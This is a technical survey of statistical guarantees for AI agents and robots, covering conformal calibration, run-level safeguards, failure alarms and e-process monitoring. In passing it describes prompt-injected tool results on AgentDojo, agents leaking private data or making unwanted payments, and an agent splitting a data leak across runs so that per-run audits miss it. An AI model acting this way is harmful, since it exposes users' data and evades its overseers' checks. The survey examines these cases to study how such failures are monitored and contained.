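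In the second experiment, the agent did change its own data. A learning program repeatedly chose a record to add to its data from one of three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It favored records for which its predictions were uncertain, but these were also more likely to violate an artificial constraint. Over ten choices, the method kept the risk of a violation at the 20% target while the program's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the risk limit.

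In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design. Over 20 rounds, the researchers trained it toward higher-scoring sequences. Without a limit, the share of unusable sequences soon rose above 80%. The method kept this share under control, and with tolerances above 60% it also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer tests. A tolerance that high is reasonable when a failure only wastes a test, but not when a failure means a deleted database.

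The practical version also departs from the theorem. Computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the past data, so the researchers instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The results suggest that this approximation worked in these tests, but the proof does not cover it.

### One round and many steps

The guarantee limits the expected loss in each round, not the total over all rounds. At a 20% risk per round, ten rounds contain two violations on average. By the union bound, limiting the risk to 0.1% per round, including the extra term for changes in the cap, would keep the chance of any violation in ten rounds to at most 1%.

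The method also assumes that the situations at the start of each round come from a fixed distribution that the agent's earlier actions do not affect. This suits separate medical questions, but not the steps of a run. We could apply the method to a run by treating the whole sequence of actions as one choice. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels, so the likelihood ratio of the run is the product of the ratios at each step. Small differences then multiply:

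| Ratio at each step | 10 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 21,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 17,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

If the new policy makes certain actions 5% more likely at every step, a 200-step run made up of those actions is about 17,000 times as likely as before. The method must allow for the next run having this weight and the maximum loss. With a 1% limit on run failures, it would need about 1.7 million recorded runs, all without a failure, compared with 99 if the policy had not changed.

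Runs of this kind may be so rare that a sample includes none. The estimated maximum weight would then be much lower than the true maximum, and the method would appear to need far less data than the proof requires.

Capping the likelihood ratio for whole runs reduces the data needed but restricts the agent. With 9,900 failure-free runs and a 1% limit, no run can become more than about 100 times as likely as under the safe policy. Spread evenly over 200 steps, that allows a ratio of only 1.023 per step. Rejection sampling also requires the agent to propose a complete run, and possibly reject it, before carrying out any of its actions. This is feasible in an accurate simulator, but in a real environment the actions would have taken effect before the run could be rejected.

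Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid reweighting by limiting how much each update can change the situations the controller encounters. They calculate the largest increase in the model's error that an update could cause, include it in the safety margin, and collect new runs before the next update. They score each run by its largest error, so the guarantee covers the whole run. But the calculation requires a limit on how strongly a change in the controller affects the system's path, and such a limit is easier to find for a physical machine than for a language model editing software. Ren and colleagues avoid this calculation for their robot planner by calibrating on whole task sequences.

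## A robot that asks for help: calibration on whole task sequences

Whole robot tasks can be exchangeable even though the steps within a task are not. In 2023, Ren and colleagues used this fact in KnowNo, an early robot planner that combines a language model with a guarantee that complete tasks succeed at a rate the user chooses.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

At each step, the language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four different next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to choose the correct one from the lettered options. It uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

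Letters work better than full sentences because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer sentences look less likely. In a test with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help in 79% of cases when it compared letters and in 100% when it compared sentences.

For a task with one decision, KnowNo uses the act-or-ask rule described at the beginning. When the robot asks, a person chooses from the answer set, or stops the robot if the right action is missing. But if the set contains only one action and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

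### One score for each task

For longer tasks, each calibration item is a complete task. The researchers label the right action at the first step, carry it out, and continue from the resulting scene until the task ends. They then record the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step.

Suppose a user wants a 75% success rate and has labelled 11 tasks. In one of them, the right actions had probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80, so the task's value is the lowest of these, 0.30. The values for all 11 tasks, from highest to lowest, are 0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.05. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the value in position 0.75 × 12 = 9, which is 0.30. By the same ranking argument as for single decisions, a new task's value falls below the threshold in three cases out of 12.

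The robot cannot calculate this value for a new task, because it does not know the right actions and has not yet seen the later scenes. Instead, it applies the threshold of 0.30 at every step.

To see why this is enough, imagine listing every possible sequence of actions and keeping those whose lowest probability is at least 0.30. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the actions in a sequence and c is the threshold, then

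min(p₁, …, p_T) ≥ c exactly when p₁ ≥ c, p₂ ≥ c, … and p_T ≥ c.

A sequence is therefore on the list exactly when each of its actions is in the answer set for its step. Calibration ensures that the right sequence is on the list with probability at least 75%, so with the same probability every answer set in the task contains the right action, as in Kotte's pipeline.

Each calibration scene comes after only correct actions. The same is true of the robot's scenes as long as every set includes the right action, because the robot takes that action if it is the only option and a person picks it otherwise. The robot can first go wrong only at a step where the set omits the right action, and the guarantee already counts that task as a failure. This is the first-error argument from imitation learning, with human help added.

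KnowNo also adjusts the threshold so that the guarantee applies to the calibration set actually in use. With 400 calibration tasks, aiming for a failure rate of about 20% gives 99% confidence that the true rate is at most 25%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later compared whole-run calibration with calibration on pooled steps in *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts*. Their controller pushes a T-shaped block. It plans eight moves at a time and uses a forecast of the block's motion to decide how many to make before looking again. A run counts as a violation if the forecast is off by more than 32 pixels during any move the controller has approved. With a 10% target and recorded demonstrations, calibrating on pooled segments of runs led to violations in 29 of 60 test runs. Calibrating on the worst error in each run reduced this to 4 of 60, but the controller then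 approved an average of 4.0 moves at a time instead of 6.9.

### Sorting toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that had to sort three toy food items onto two plates according to a person's tastes. The prompt included only some of those tastes, so the robot often could not know the right plate. The target was 75%, and the two methods that could ask for help ran for 50 trials each.

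| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Help almost doubled the success rate, but the robot worked alone in only 8% of trials. KnowNo's plans succeeded in 76% of trials, almost exactly the 75% target. However, 50 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 86%. The robot completed the task in 74% of trials because one grasp failed.

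Simple Set is an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of confidence until their probabilities sum to the target. With a nominal target of 75%, it asked for help at 87% of steps. The researchers then searched in simulation for the nominal target at which Simple Set matched KnowNo's plan success, and found it was 58%. At that setting, Simple Set still asked for help more often than KnowNo, and a user could not have known to enter 58% without a similar search.

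In a separate kitchen experiment with one decision per task and an 85% target, the planner chose correctly 87% of the time with either PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5. It needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two lettered options regardless of their content.

### The price of a longer task

If errors at different steps are independent, a 75% target for a task of T steps requires each answer set to contain the right action with probability 0.75^(1/T). The last column of the table shows the resulting threshold for a hypothetical model that gives the right action a probability below x in a fraction x² of cases.

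| Steps | Coverage needed per step | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 0.017 |

If this robot rated its top two options 0.90 and 0.06, it would act in a three-step task but ask for help in a 100-step task. The threshold falls less if the hard steps are concentrated in a few tasks, and calibration on whole tasks accounts for this automatically.

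Longer tasks also give the robot more occasions to ask for help. If requests are independent and occur at 58% of steps, 93% of three-step tasks will include at least one, close to the 92% that Ren and colleagues observed. Under the same independence assumption, a robot that asked at 1% of steps would interrupt someone in 63% of 100-step tasks.

Labelling takes longer too. Labelling the 400 multi-step calibration tasks took about four hours, or roughly 12 seconds per step if each task had three steps. At that pace, 400 tasks of 100 steps would take about 133 hours.

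Decision sequences quickly grow long when robots work in teams. Ten robots working for ten time steps make 100 decisions, all of which must be right. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams whose robots choose their actions one after another. To ask people for help less often, an uncertain team can first choose again in a different order, repeating this until every robot has only one option left.

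The paper argues that this preserves the guarantee because the order can also vary in the calibration tasks. But retrying selects the orders in which the model is most confident. Suppose one order leaves a right and a wrong option, and another leaves only the wrong one. A random order would keep the right option half the time, but a team that retries until only one option is left would always end up with the wrong one.

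Training the model can make the robot ask for help less often without changing the guarantee. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to move around a small grid and handle objects. Their method rewards right answers and penalizes the model when an answer set contains a wrong action alongside the right one. They then calibrated the trained model on whole missions, as in KnowNo.

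| Target success rate | Steps with a request | Missions without a request |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Before training, the model had to ask for help at every step to meet the 95% target. Ordinary training lowered this to 12.7% of steps, and the penalty lowered it to 9.7%, but half of the missions still needed a person. The success rate with help was above the target in every row. For the 85% target, it was 97%.

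An operator can also let the robot act when several options remain, and have it ask only if the set is larger than a chosen size. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, simulated this for a model that follows directions through buildings. Without help, the model reached its destination in 71.2% of runs. When it asked only if more than 15 options remained, it asked at 6.4% of steps and succeeded in 76.9% of runs. Success rose to 91.1% when it asked at 32.3% of steps. When it asked whenever more than one option remained, it asked at 68.7% of steps and succeeded in 98.8% of runs. Acting with several options left gives up KnowNo's guarantee, because the robot may choose a wrong action even when the set contains the right one.

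All these methods need confidence scores that distinguish right actions from wrong ones. Calibration can correct scores that are consistently too high, but if the scores barely separate right from wrong, the sets have to include almost everything. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which gave a language-model planner better reasoning about ambiguous instructions, found that its conformal version performed worse than asking the model directly for the plausible options, although only the conformal version had a guarantee. Confidence may be even less informative for agents on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through such tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, while only 31% of runs succeeded. Their confidence was a poor predictor of which runs would fail until near the end. This confidence was about the whole task, so probabilities for the next action could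 be more useful.

### Runs that differ from the calibration tasks

KnowNo's guarantee depends on a person who brings the robot back to the calibrated path whenever it is unsure. Li and colleagues tested what happens without that person. They calibrated their block-pushing controller on human demonstrations, then let it act on its own in a simulator. The forecast error exceeded the limit in 15 of 60 runs. After they recalibrated on 48 of the controller's own runs, this fell to 2 of 60, but the controller had to plan almost twice as often, 55 times per 100 moves instead of 29. It finished the task about as often, in 7 runs instead of 6. The second calibration was still imperfect, because in those 48 runs the controller always made all eight planned moves before replanning, and replanning more often leads it into different situations.

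Help can make a run differ from the calibration runs. Feliren and colleagues calibrated on runs in which the navigation model followed its own choices, including wrong turns. A helper's correction takes the model to places it would not otherwise have reached, so the guarantee does not cover runs with help. KnowNo avoids this problem because its calibration tasks contain only correct actions, and correct help leads to scenes like the ones in those tasks.

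The helper must therefore answer correctly. With KnowNo, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per three-step trial. If people got 5% of answers wrong, the failure rate would rise by up to 9 percentage points. In a 100-step task with ten questions, independent mistakes at the same rate would make 40% of runs fail. Neither experiment measured the effect of wrong answers, because the robot that sorted food had a simulated person with fixed tastes as its helper, and the navigation model had a program that knew the whole map.

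New surroundings can break the guarantee even if the helper is perfect. Feliren and colleagues measured the share of runs in which every set contained the right action. When they drew calibration and test runs at random from the same pool, this share was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on new ones, it fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The average share of steps whose set contained the right action stayed above its target throughout, so an operator who monitored only that average would have missed the problem.

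In *CoFineLLM*, by contrast, Wang and colleagues calibrated on one kind of grid and tested on another with different objects. The guarantee does not cover such a change, but the planner still succeeded in 98.1% of 80 missions, above its 95% target. The new grid was smaller, which may have made the missions easier.

### Several right actions

The method as described so far assumes one right action per step. But if someone asks for a soda, a Coke and a Sprite on the table are both acceptable. In such cases, Ren and colleagues use the acceptable action that the model rates highest as the right answer for calibration. This lets the robot avoid needless questions. For example, when someone asked for a drink and all three on the counter were acceptable, the answer set contained only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking.

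In a longer task, each choice can change the scenes that follow. Three blocks, for example, can go into a box in six different orders. KnowNo's calibration covers only the order that results from taking the model's highest-rated acceptable action at every step. The person helping must choose the same way, so the robot lists the options by rating and asks for the first acceptable one. If the person prefers another acceptable block, the robot enters a sequence that calibration did not cover, and the guarantee no longer applies.

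For software agents, it may be unclear which actions were right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that whether a step is correct may depend on the final outcome. Researchers could then label that step for calibration only after the run ended, and the label might be different if the later actions were different.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) instead requires the set to contain every acceptable action. If two acceptable actions have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, KnowNo records 0.60 for that step and this method records 0.25. Using the lower value leads to larger sets and more questions, but makes the robot less likely to guess what an ambiguous instruction means. In one of KnowNo's kitchen examples, a user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two sodas and two drawers. The set contained only the option of putting the Coke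 in the top drawer. The user did want this, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias toward top drawers.

Later scenes still depend on which action was taken in each calibration task, so including every acceptable action does not remove the problem of different sequences.

### Plans that the robot cannot carry out

KnowNo's guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot sees the scene accurately and completes each action. In the kitchen experiment, the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Its plans were right in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. In the food-sorting experiment, the researchers avoided scenes with items that the vision system confused, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, and put tape on some items to make them easier to grip. The arm then failed once in about 150 movements. At that rate,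 49% of 100-action tasks would include at least one failed movement.

Yuan and colleagues include some of these failures in the calibration. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and has a language model describe the results. A second model chooses among the descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If several options remain, the robot asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide its arm and uses the correction as training data.

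With an 85% target and 80 calibration sequences of two or three decisions each, people intervened in 6% of the steps on a task where the robot places a cup in a bin. They intervened in 10% when a person watched the robot and decided when to step in, and in 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several trained policies disagreed. The guarantee still assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. Training on the corrections also changes the robot's movements, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate again before using the new policy.

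## Certifying whole runs of tool-using and simulated agents

Calibrating KnowNo requires knowing the right action at every step. An agent that searches documents and calls software tools may have many acceptable sequences of actions, and it is often easier to judge the finished run by whether its answer was supported or whether it leaked private data.

Conformal risk control can use a single loss for each finished run, much as KnowNo uses a single score for each task. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, because only the runs need to be exchangeable. Runs are exchangeable if their tasks are drawn at random from one source and the agent starts each run afresh. They may not be if the agent carries notes from one run to the next.

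### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this idea to agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then answer. Their system gives each step a risk score r between 0 and 1, such as one minus the confidence that a retrieved passage supports the question. For a run of T steps, the combined score is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T).

Step scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give a run score of 0.16. If the step scores were accurate and independent probabilities of failure, the run score would be the chance of at least one failure. The guarantee holds even if they aren't, because the system uses the run score only to decide which runs to accept.

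The system accepts a run if its score is at most λ. Otherwise it intervenes by searching again, calling a safer tool, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. A run has a loss of 1 if the system accepts it and a later audit finds a failure at any step, and 0 otherwise. Calibration picks the highest λ that conformal risk control allows. With 99 calibration runs and an 8% target, the system can accept at most seven failed calibration runs at this threshold, because the rule counts the new run as an eighth failure. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its expected loss is at most 8%.

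The usual condition is that more caution never increases the loss. This holds automatically when the system accepts or rejects runs after they finish, because lowering the threshold accepts fewer runs without changing what happened in any of them. The condition could fail if the threshold also affected the agent during the run, for example by triggering another search.

The loss is zero whenever the system intervenes, even if the second search leads to a wrong answer or the agent has already sent an email. The limit also applies to all runs together, as with KnowNo's requests for help, rather than to the accepted runs alone.

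Opoku and Banahene tested the method at an 8% target, without using a paid language model. They used simulated data and SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages. Partway through each test, retrieval became less reliable, and in some tests the tools did too. The table shows the share of runs after the change that failed but were accepted by the system.

| Test | Data | Final answer only | Whole run | Whole run, adjusted for drift |
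|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chain | Simulated | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval and tools | Simulated | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Passage retrieval | SQuAD | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Running agent with a counting tool | SQuAD | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Calibration on the final answer alone missed the target in every test, because an answer can look sound even when its evidence is not. Whole-run calibration without an adjustment also missed the target in the last test, at 22.9%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the runs after the change were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

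With the adjustment, the system intervened on 86.4% of the harder tasks in that test and accepted the other 13.6%. About 40% of the accepted runs had failed (5.5% of all the harder tasks). Most of the interventions were still justified, because retrieval alone failed in 91.4% of the tasks. At most 8.6% of runs were therefore free of failures, and the system accepted nearly all of them.

The adjustment gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. If most of the weight falls on a few runs, the effective sample is small, and the threshold has to be stricter. For m candidate thresholds and a confidence of 1 − δ, the weighted loss must be below the target by

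√(ln(m/δ) / (2 × effective sample size)).

The last test had an effective sample of about 321 runs. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the required margin would be 10.9 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target, so no threshold would qualify. For any threshold to qualify, the test would need at least 594 effective runs.

Even then, the guarantee allows the loss to exceed the target by L × W. W measures how far current runs have moved from the weighted calibration runs, and L is the most the failure rate can change per unit of that distance. Nobody knows either number in advance. On simulated data, Opoku and Banahene estimated a typical total margin of 67.5 percentage points after the change, while the system accepted failures in only 0.3% of runs and intervened in 97.7%. They present the margin as a warning sign, not a certificate.

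### Stopping before the harm

Judging a run after it finishes is too late for an agent that can send private data or money. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) instead stops the agent just before the first action whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if the actions before the stop caused any harm on a fixed list, such as a leak or an unwanted payment. Raising the threshold never stops the run earlier, and a recorded harm stays recorded, so the loss never falls as the threshold rises. The guarantee therefore covers whole runs, keeping the expected share in which harm occurs before the stop at or below α.

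To calibrate, the researchers replay recorded runs and check where each threshold would have stopped them. This gives the right answer only if the safeguard does nothing the agent can see until it stops the run. If it issued warnings or let the agent try again, the agent might act differently, and calibration would need new runs with those warnings or retries in place.

Yu and colleagues replayed 984 runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results may contain hostile instructions. They compared their rule, which is calibrated on whole runs, with one that limits the share of harmful steps and so scores a run with one leak among 20 actions at only 5%. In three of the four settings they report, the step-based rule met its limit but did not reduce the share of runs that caused harm, which was 13.3% in two settings and 22.5% in the third. The whole-run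 rule kept average harm within the limit, but when the limit was strict it stopped almost every run.

How much harmless work a safeguard must stop depends on how well its scorer separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 20% of the emails an agent tries to send would leak private data, and the scorer cannot distinguish them from the rest. If the safeguard lets a share q of all emails through, harm occurs in 0.2 × q of cases. A 5% limit then requires q to be at most 25%, so the safeguard must stop at least 75% of the harmless emails.

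G-CARB is designed to avoid this by giving the scorer the chain of records that links private data to the proposed action. On AgentDojo, the same number of randomly chosen records worked about as well. The chain helped more in tests the researchers built themselves, where it let the scorer distinguish real leaks from unrelated private files.

### Alarms before a failure

A robot that is losing its balance may need help well before it falls. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) adds an alarm to an already trained policy and lets the user choose how far ahead of a failure it must sound. The paper proves that the rate of unpreempted failures, meaning those with no alarm early enough, stays below a chosen limit. The proof holds for any policy if the calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable.

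Calibration can limit how many failures an alarm misses. Suppose nine past runs failed, and the highest risk scores they reached at least ten steps before failing were 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.20. To miss at most 20% of failures, the alarm should sound at 0.35, the eighth-highest score. By the usual ranking argument, a new failing run has a two-in-ten chance of staying below that threshold until fewer than ten steps remain. Requiring 20 steps of warning gives each run less time to reach a high score, so the threshold stays the same or falls, and a lower threshold means more false alarms.

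This kind of alarm needs examples of failures, which may be scarce. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* shows that about 1/ε examples can be enough to limit the share of missed dangers to ε. In the simple version, a 1% limit requires 99 failed runs, and an agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 9,900 runs to produce them. A simulator can produce these failures more cheaply and without damage.

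A limit on missed failures does not limit false alarms, since an alarm that sounds at the start of every run misses no failures. Katz and colleagues therefore also train their alarm to reduce false alarms. In small simulated systems, where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the alarm came close to that rate. They also confirmed the training method in simulations of a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they broke exchangeability, they observed "relatively graceful degradation" in the rate of unpreempted failures.

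Designers can limit false alarms directly by calibrating on successful runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies robot controllers that follow camera images and written instructions, and records the highest score in each successful run. If the alarm threshold is set from those values, at most a share α of new successful runs trigger it. The paper also describes a calibration that accounts for both false alarms and missed early warnings.

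*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind that keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, its false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%, near the target, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed at once. On one set of tasks, the alarm sounded in 48% of failing runs before the time at which the fastest successful run finished. The tests on real robots used only five calibration runs, but a 10% limit needs at least nine.

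### What clean test runs can prove

All these methods can certify an agent that often fails, because they stop or reject enough of its runs. To use an agent without such a safeguard, an operator has to show that the agent itself rarely fails.

If the true failure rate is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit after n clean runs is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

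p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the third figure to about 47,000. At 1,000 actions per run, even 29,956 clean runs contain 30 million actions.

Common safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest test set the paper reviews, the limit is 0.14%. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would give none in a 313-prompt test 73% of the time.

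Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies trained control policies in simulation, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. It suggests starting with a small test and adding runs only if certification still looks possible. But the calculation assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tester who keeps adding runs after a failure until the agent passes gives it several chances, so bad agents pass more often than the stated confidence implies.

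Conformal calibration needs 9,999 runs for a limit of 1 in 10,000, a third of the number in the table, because its limit holds only on average over calibration sets. If none of those 9,999 runs failed, the 95% upper limit for this particular agent would still be 3 in 10,000.

Testing stages separately can be much more efficient if harm requires success at every stage. In the example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, ten failed attempts at each of four milestones covered 169 attempts at a dangerous task. By the same formula, 16 failed attempts at each milestone cover about 1,000 if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, coverage rises only from 10 attempts to about 15. The gain comes from multiplying four small chances of success, and it does not carry over to ordinary tasks, where a single error can cause failure.

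### Forecasting failures that tests do not contain

When 30,000 runs are too many, developers can try to extrapolate from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for harmful answers to single questions. The researchers measured the probability p of a harmful answer to each question, whereas a normal test records only whether the model's one answer was harmful. This probability may be one in a million for one question and one in a thousand for another.

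They found that each tenfold increase in the number of questions tends to multiply −ln p for the riskiest question by roughly the same factor, where p is the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions have probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases give 6.1 and 4.1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A deployment with 100,000 questions should therefore contain one with about a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, even if a test of 1,000 questions produced no harmful answers.

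Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten riskiest questions in each test. For questions seeking instructions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during a whole deployment. With 1,000 test questions, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

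Errors of this size can be acceptable when a developer is deciding where to look for problems, but they are too large for the forecast to serve as a guarantee. The method is also harder to apply to agents. The researchers could often calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, whereas an agent's run also depends on how its tools respond. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times to estimate its failure probability would take 100,000 runs, more than three times the number in the table above. Testers could reduce the total by stopping early on tasks that looked safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest for questions.

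Their forecasts assume that test and deployment questions come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that no method can predict failures on a rare kind of input from common inputs that carry little information about it. The paper therefore trains the agent to make its failures more predictable. The training procedure repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and measures the error in predicting the deployment's worst scores from the test set. Training to reduce this error made the worst failures much easier to forecast, with little or no loss in safety or performance.

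### Choosing what counts as one run

A limit of 1% per run allows an average of 100 failures in 10,000 runs, but some operators will see many more. All 10,000 runs share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. With the minimum of 99 calibration runs, about one operator in 20 would get a threshold with a true failure rate above 3%, and so would expect more than 300 failures.

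The operator can also choose what counts as a run, since the mathematics doesn't define it. If a software project takes 1,000 actions, the operator can certify it as one run with a 1% limit. If the operator instead divides it into ten runs of 100 actions and certifies each at 1%, up to 10% of projects could contain a failure. Some harms might also go uncounted. If the agent copies private data into a note in one run and emails the note in the next, an audit that examines each run separately may find nothing wrong in either.

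Dividing a project into separate runs can also break exchangeability, because later runs work with files left by earlier ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, found that tests with clean starts mispredicted what happened when agents worked in a shared workspace. When runs share a workspace, the whole series is a safer unit than a single run.

The calibration unit can also be an entire deployment. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs below 1%, an operator could calibrate on 99 complete deployments, or 990,000 runs. Calibrating on individual runs and applying the union bound would take 999,999 runs, so the larger unit saves almost no data, as was also the case when moving from decisions to runs.

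### New models, new tools and longer tasks

A calibrated threshold applies to one combination of model, tools and tasks. A new model may make different mistakes and give different scores to the same actions. A new tool allows actions that did not appear in the old runs. Longer tasks raise the combined score in ToolChain-CRC even if each step is as safe as before. Steps that each score 0.02 give a run score of 0.18 after ten steps and 0.87 after 100. A threshold from short runs would then reject most long ones. With other scores, it could instead let through too many failures.

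Zhao and colleagues examine how much of the old evidence remains valid after a system is changed. They replay each recorded run up to the point where the changed system would first act differently. If it would never act differently, the old result still counts. If the change only makes a safeguard stop the run earlier, the record is enough as long as it shows whether harm occurred before the stop. But if the agent would continue differently, they cannot tell from the record what would have happened next.

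Longer runs are more likely to include a step where a new model chooses a different action from the old one. If the new model had a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, independently of the other steps, 37% of 100-step runs would remain unchanged, but only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps would.

The researchers tested this on an agent that runs commands in an isolated computer environment. They considered two new safeguards that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A record of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide on either safeguard, because the old system had never refused a command. They then restored the saved state at each refusal and reran only what followed. This method led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

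Even this approach assumes that everything else stays the same. Telling the agent about a new safeguard can change its behavior before the safeguard acts. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, leaving the operator no reason to recalibrate until the runs begin to look different.

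## Monitoring a run in progress: the E-valuator test

An operator who watches a run as it happens can stop it before it wastes more money or does more damage. But each check adds to the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. A monitor that makes 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, stops 63% of good runs.

Checks on the same run are rarely independent, because each one uses most of the same evidence as the last. This overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates trials of a measure that has no effect on pupils, in which researchers check the growing data 100 times and stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level. A false effect is found in 37.6% of these trials, compared with 99.4% if the checks were independent. With no limit on the number of checks, the rate can reach 100%, according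 to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

The union bound offers one solution. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 100 checks below 1%, the designer limits the chance at each check to 0.01%. But the designer must know the number of checks in advance, and an agent's run may end after 10 steps or 1,000.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

A test based on an e-process stays valid no matter how many times it is checked. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain an e-process as the wealth of someone who bets against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of money and reinvests their entire wealth in every round, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. Nobody can expect to profit from fair odds, so a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

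A monitor tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Suppose a verifier, a model that rates the agent's work, marks each step as fine or poor. It marks 20% of steps as poor in successful runs and 40% in failing ones, whatever the earlier marks were. A poor mark is twice as likely in a failing run, so it doubles the bettor's wealth. A fine mark multiplies the wealth by 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. In a successful run the average factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the game is fair.

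Five poor marks in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 32. The alarm sounds once the wealth reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20, a threshold that limits false alarms to 5%, so here it sounds at the fifth step. If the fifth mark is fine instead, the wealth drops from 16 to 12, and a poor sixth mark then raises it to 24, which sets off the alarm.

In general, an e-process is a score that never goes below zero and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whenever the observer decides to stop. Ville's inequality then limits how often it can mislead:

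P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

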